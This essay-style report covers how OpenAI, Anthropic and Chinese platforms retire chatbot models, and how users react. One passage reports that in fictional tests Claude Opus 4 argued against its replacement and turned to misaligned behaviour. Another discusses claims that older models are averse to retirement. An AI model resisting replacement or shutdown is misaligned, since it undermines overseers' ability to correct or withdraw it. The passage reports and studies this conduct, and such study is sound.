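Advance notice gives people time to test the replacement, rewrite their prompts, finish projects and save what they want to keep. OpenAI gave most users no notice in August 2025 and about two weeks in February 2026. Since then it has usually given about a month. The dates below come from OpenAI's release notes and, for later notes, from the copies in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. Those for GPT-5.5 come from Jin (2026), *Новую GPT-5.5 уже отправляют на пенсию. Модель исчезнет из ChatGPT 14 октября*.

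| Withdrawn from ChatGPT | Announced | End date | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 28 May 2026 | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |
| GPT-5.5 | By 17 September 2026 | 14 October 2026 | At least 27 days |
| Advanced and Standard voice modes | 10 November 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 31 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23 November 2026 | 23 December 2026 (planned) | 30 days |

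OpenAI did not explain why it kept o3 three times as long as GPT-4.5 after the announcement. Cost may have been one reason, since Altman said in 2025 that GPT-4.5 needed a lot of GPUs.

Developers who use the API get more notice. In 2026 OpenAI emailed them a list of older models, including several GPT-4o variants, that it would shut down over the next three to six months, according to *Deprecation notice*, a post on the company's forum.

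Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model and emails the API customers who are using it. The dates in its *Model deprecations* show that notice periods have become shorter. When Anthropic announced in June 2025 that it would retire Claude Opus 3, developers had 189 days to switch to another model. Every retirement date it has set since December 2025 came with 60 to 62 days' notice.

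Advance notice makes a retirement easier for people who depend on a model for work, because they can switch before the deadline. It also gives opponents time to organise and the developer time to change its mind. In August 2025, OpenAI gave thirty days' notice that it would retire Standard Voice Mode, but the mode was still available fifteen months later, when OpenAI announced its retirement again. By then nearly everyone who spoke to ChatGPT was using a newer voice model, GPT-Live, so few people had a reason to object.

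So far, promises of notice have not prevented developers from acting in an emergency, though a promise that did would be dangerous. OpenAI's API policy includes an exception for safety, and Anthropic's usual notice period did not delay the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### How people reacted to the later retirements

By the time OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4.5 and o3, only paying users could use them, and only after turning them on in their settings. OpenAI described both as older models "with limited usage". The retirements probably mattered to few users, though some of them had gone to considerable trouble to keep using the models.

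GPT-5.5 was a current model, and its retirement caused a louder reaction. OpenAI released it in April 2026 and withdrew it from every ChatGPT plan and from Codex, its coding tool, less than six months later. *永别了，GPT-5.5* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reported an immediate outcry in the comments under OpenAI's announcement. The article exaggerates when it calls the withdrawal a forced relocation with no transition period, because Jin had reported the date more than two weeks earlier. It also objects that newer models tend to reason longer before answering, so moving to one can cost more money.

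Users made a similar complaint about GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI introduced for paying users on 9 July. When the company announced in November that it would retire the model, fans said its successor, GPT-6.2, was worse, and some called the change "painful" (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*).

Users of other companies' models have borrowed Keep4o's arguments. In *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*, a post on Google's developer forum, a Gemini 2.5 Pro user accuses Google of the same "bait-and-switch" as OpenAI, encouraging people to build trust and routines around a model and then taking it away. The only advice in reply was to use the official feedback form.

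Protest has clearly become routine, but it is harder to say whether it has become smaller, because Wu's count of posts ends in March 2026 and there is no comparable count for the later retirements. Headlines about upset fans don't show how many people were involved. Despite the protests, OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.5 on the date it had announced, and as of early December it still planned to retire GPT-5.6 Sol on the 23rd.

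Replacing models sooner may also limit how attached people become to them. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default for 451 days. GPT-5.6 Sol will have been available for 167 days if OpenAI keeps to its plan, and free users never had it. Since bonds with a chatbot usually form gradually, a model that lasts half a year should attract fewer devoted defenders. People might also come to expect every model to disappear. But frequent replacement gives those who build their work around a model more reason to complain, because they have to adapt to a new one twice a year. The reported complaints about GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 are mostly of this practical kind.

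### Access after a model's retirement

A developer can retire a model for most people but let some keep using it. OpenAI does this mainly for organisations, whose administrators can still turn on older models for a limited period, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

Some exceptions have no end date. After 23 December, OpenAI will keep GPT-5.6 Sol available through an offering called Daybreak Blue. Organisations whose data OpenAI processes in the United Arab Emirates will keep GPT-5.6 Terra, a related model, "for now", according to Releasebot. This is probably because OpenAI does not yet run the newer GPT-6.1 Terra there, a reason that applies whether or not customers prefer the old model.

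Anthropic has gone furthest in keeping a retired model available to individuals. It retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but still offers it to all paying users on claude.ai and to developers who apply. Anthropic explains in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it started with this model because users and researchers loved its character and found it interesting to study. It has not promised to do the same for other models. It says it can't keep them all because serving twice as many models costs roughly twice as much.

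Temporary access makes a retirement easier by giving more time to the people who would find an abrupt stop hardest. Opus 3, by contrast, is officially retired but has open-ended access. Subscribers can still talk to it every day, so its retirement shows little about whether its admirers would accept losing it. Anthropic described Opus 3 as its most aligned model at the time of its release, and keeping a popular, harmless model available does no obvious damage. The risk is that users will expect the same for a model that the developer has good reason to withdraw. Campaigners already cite Opus 3 as a precedent, and 量子位 half-jokingly advised OpenAI to learn from Anthropic.

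### Adjusting the new model's personality

OpenAI also tries to give replacement models the qualities people miss in the old ones. Users can choose a base style and tone in ChatGPT's personalisation menu and adjust characteristics such as warmth and emoji use. On 22 January 2026, a week before announcing GPT-4o's second retirement, OpenAI also rewrote the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make the model more conversational by default.

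OpenAI does not always change its models' tone in the same direction, so a user who likes the current tone may lose it in the next update. On 10 February, three days before it removed GPT-4o, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant's answers "more measured and grounded in tone". In October it updated GPT-6 for free users to be more concise and less flattering, according to Releasebot.

These settings are likely to help people who liked GPT-4o's friendliness but were not attached to that particular model. They can do little for someone who believes, like the user who mourned Rui, that a companion cannot exist without GPT-4o. In October 2025, OpenAI also added a section to the Model Spec that discourages language likely to isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the model, even if they see it as a companion. This rules out much of what people who wanted a partner were asking for.

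If the settings work, users may become attached to a personality that continues from one model to the next, and OpenAI could then retire each model without much protest. But this would not help if a problem affected the whole series, because OpenAI would also have to withdraw the personality, and people might have spent years with it.

### Keeping the weights

Anthropic set out its policy on old models in November 2025, three months after the San Francisco funeral for Claude 3. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) lists four costs of retiring a model, including the loss to people who find it especially useful or compelling, even when newer ones are more capable. Retirement also stops researchers from studying old models, and it could matter to the models themselves if they have morally relevant preferences or experiences, which Anthropic called the most speculative concern.

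Retiring models also poses a safety risk. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced, especially by a model that did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but resorted to "concerning misaligned behaviors" when the scenario left it no other option. Anthropic trains its models to respond better in such situations. The company also wants to make real retirements less alarming to models, so that they have less reason to resist.

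Anthropic therefore committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model, and of models it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also committed to interviewing each model before retirement and recording any preferences about how the company should develop future models, though it does not promise to act on them.

Anthropic first tried the interview with Claude Sonnet 3.6. The model's answers about its retirement were generally neutral, but they included requests to standardise the process and to give more support to users who valued a model that was about to be retired. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a support page for those users.

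Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process. In its interview, it expressed an interest in sharing its thoughts outside conversations with users. Anthropic suggested a blog, and Opus 3 agreed. The company promised to post the model's essays weekly for at least three months, reviewing but not editing them. Anthropic acknowledges that a model's answers can depend on the context of the interview and on whether the model believes the interview is genuine. The company also suggested the blog itself, so the blog is weak evidence of a stable preference.

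Anthropic has retired seven more models since Opus 3, most recently Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026. It still only "hopes" to make past models publicly available again someday. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the company's commitments excellent first steps that went beyond anything other AI companies had done, but he also wanted practical ways to preserve access.

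Others object to the retirements themselves. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an unfinished essay for the research group Anima Labs, Starlight (2026) argues that many older Claude models are strongly averse to being retired and that retiring them is disrespectful. Newer models are much less averse in the group's data. Starlight suspects that they have adapted psychologically to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic's training worked as intended. The models' answers alone can't settle this, because a model that no longer minds retirement and one that has only learned not to object could give the same answers.

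Keeping the weights makes it easier to decide to switch a model off, because the decision is not final. An operator that is only fairly sure a model is dangerous can stop it now and restore it if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. If Anthropic is right about its models' behaviour, the models would also have less reason to resist. But campaigners still have a reason to hope, and the operator can give in to them later. Keeping the weights still seems better than deleting them, which would make every retirement a much bigger decision.

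### Publishing the weights

OpenAI could also let anyone download GPT-4o. It did this with two other models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025, two days before it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Both were text-only reasoning models that the company intended people to run on their own hardware.

In October 2026, the Keep4o supporter BlueBeba published a proposal for archiving retired models in general. Once OpenAI had stopped developing a model, it would release only the finished weights, under a suitable licence, and would no longer have to pay to run it. 量子位 reported that BlueBeba accused OpenAI of treating GPT-4o as outdated enough to retire yet valuable enough to lock away forever.

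OpenAI's position is not really contradictory, since a model can be too little used to justify running it while competitors could still learn something useful from it. But the proposal, unlike any other measure, would make users independent of the company's next decision. Someone who ran GPT-4o on their own computer, or through another company, could keep the same version for as long as they liked, without a router sending their messages to another model or an update changing its tone. Researchers could also examine the model at the centre of the lawsuits without asking OpenAI's permission.

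Users' independence from OpenAI is also the main argument against publishing GPT-4o's weights, because OpenAI could not recall them, and a licence restricting their use would not stop people who ignored it. If people had been running their own copies in April 2025, OpenAI could not have rolled back that month's sycophantic update for everyone. Other companies could offer GPT-4o as a companion to lonely people or children, and families who thought it had harmed someone could not get it withdrawn.

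The March 2025 version of GPT-4o that the opensource4o coalition wants may have produced many of the personas Lopez studied.

Publishing a dangerous system's weights would make it practically impossible to switch off. GPT-4o is far less capable than current models, so releasing it would not create danger on the scale that people worried about superintelligence have in mind. But the alleged harm came from long emotional conversations, which an old model can have just as easily as a new one. OpenAI has good reason to keep control of GPT-4o while courts are still considering whether it contributed to several deaths. A promise to keep the weights and give access to researchers who apply would serve most of the purposes of an archive. It would not give people their companions back, but publishing the weights might not either, since they contain none of a user's history or saved memories.

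### China's rules on emotional dependence

The Chinese government is trying to limit dependence itself. Doubao and Qwen dropped their companion features on 15 July 2026, the day the government's interim measures on human-like AI services took effect. The measures, as quoted in *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (姜, 2026), forbid providers to pander excessively to users, or to induce emotional dependence or addiction, in ways that damage people's real relationships. They also forbid offering minors virtual relatives, partners or other intimate relationships. The first provision covers flattery and dependence together, and critics of GPT-4o also see them as parts of the same problem.

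The provisions 姜 quotes don't ban companions for adults, so the platforms seem to have gone further than the wording required. They may have found it easier to remove all user-created characters than to check each user's age and judge who was too dependent.

One student saw the announcement on 3 July, twelve days before the shutdown. She had talked to the same character for 673 days. Because somebody else had created it, she could not transfer their conversations, and when she tried to rebuild it in another application, it gave rambling answers. A woman who had just lost a relative found out that her companion was gone only when she tried to talk to it three days after the shutdown.

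Users filed nearly a thousand complaints on consumer websites, according to 姜, and some sued. They gave the suggested replacement app bad reviews and refused to move their data to it. Rumours spread that the removal was only temporary. One man ordered 500 grams of cow dung to be sent to a platform founder's address. By mid-August the platforms had not responded publicly.

Many of the protesters insisted that they weren't emotionally dependent on their companions and were only defending their "digital intellectual property", which they hoped would sound more reasonable to outsiders. China's new rules gave them another reason to say this. The government had told providers to prevent emotional dependence, so admitting to it could weaken the protesters' case. GPT-4o's defenders didn't have this problem and could speak openly about love, though they risked ridicule.

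The removals are further evidence that companies can withdraw companions quickly when the law gives them a reason, even if many users object. If the rules also stop new services from encouraging dependence, later withdrawals should hurt fewer people. But some users moved their companions elsewhere. Xue Hanlin, a graduate student at Peking University, published a free tool for exporting conversations, and more than 200 people saved the instructions. Another user paid to export 35,000 messages and rebuilt her companion in a different app within days. He could no longer track the time, so he couldn't remind her to go to bed, but she was happy to have him back. Others loaded their conversations into programs on their own computers, where no platform can delete the character.
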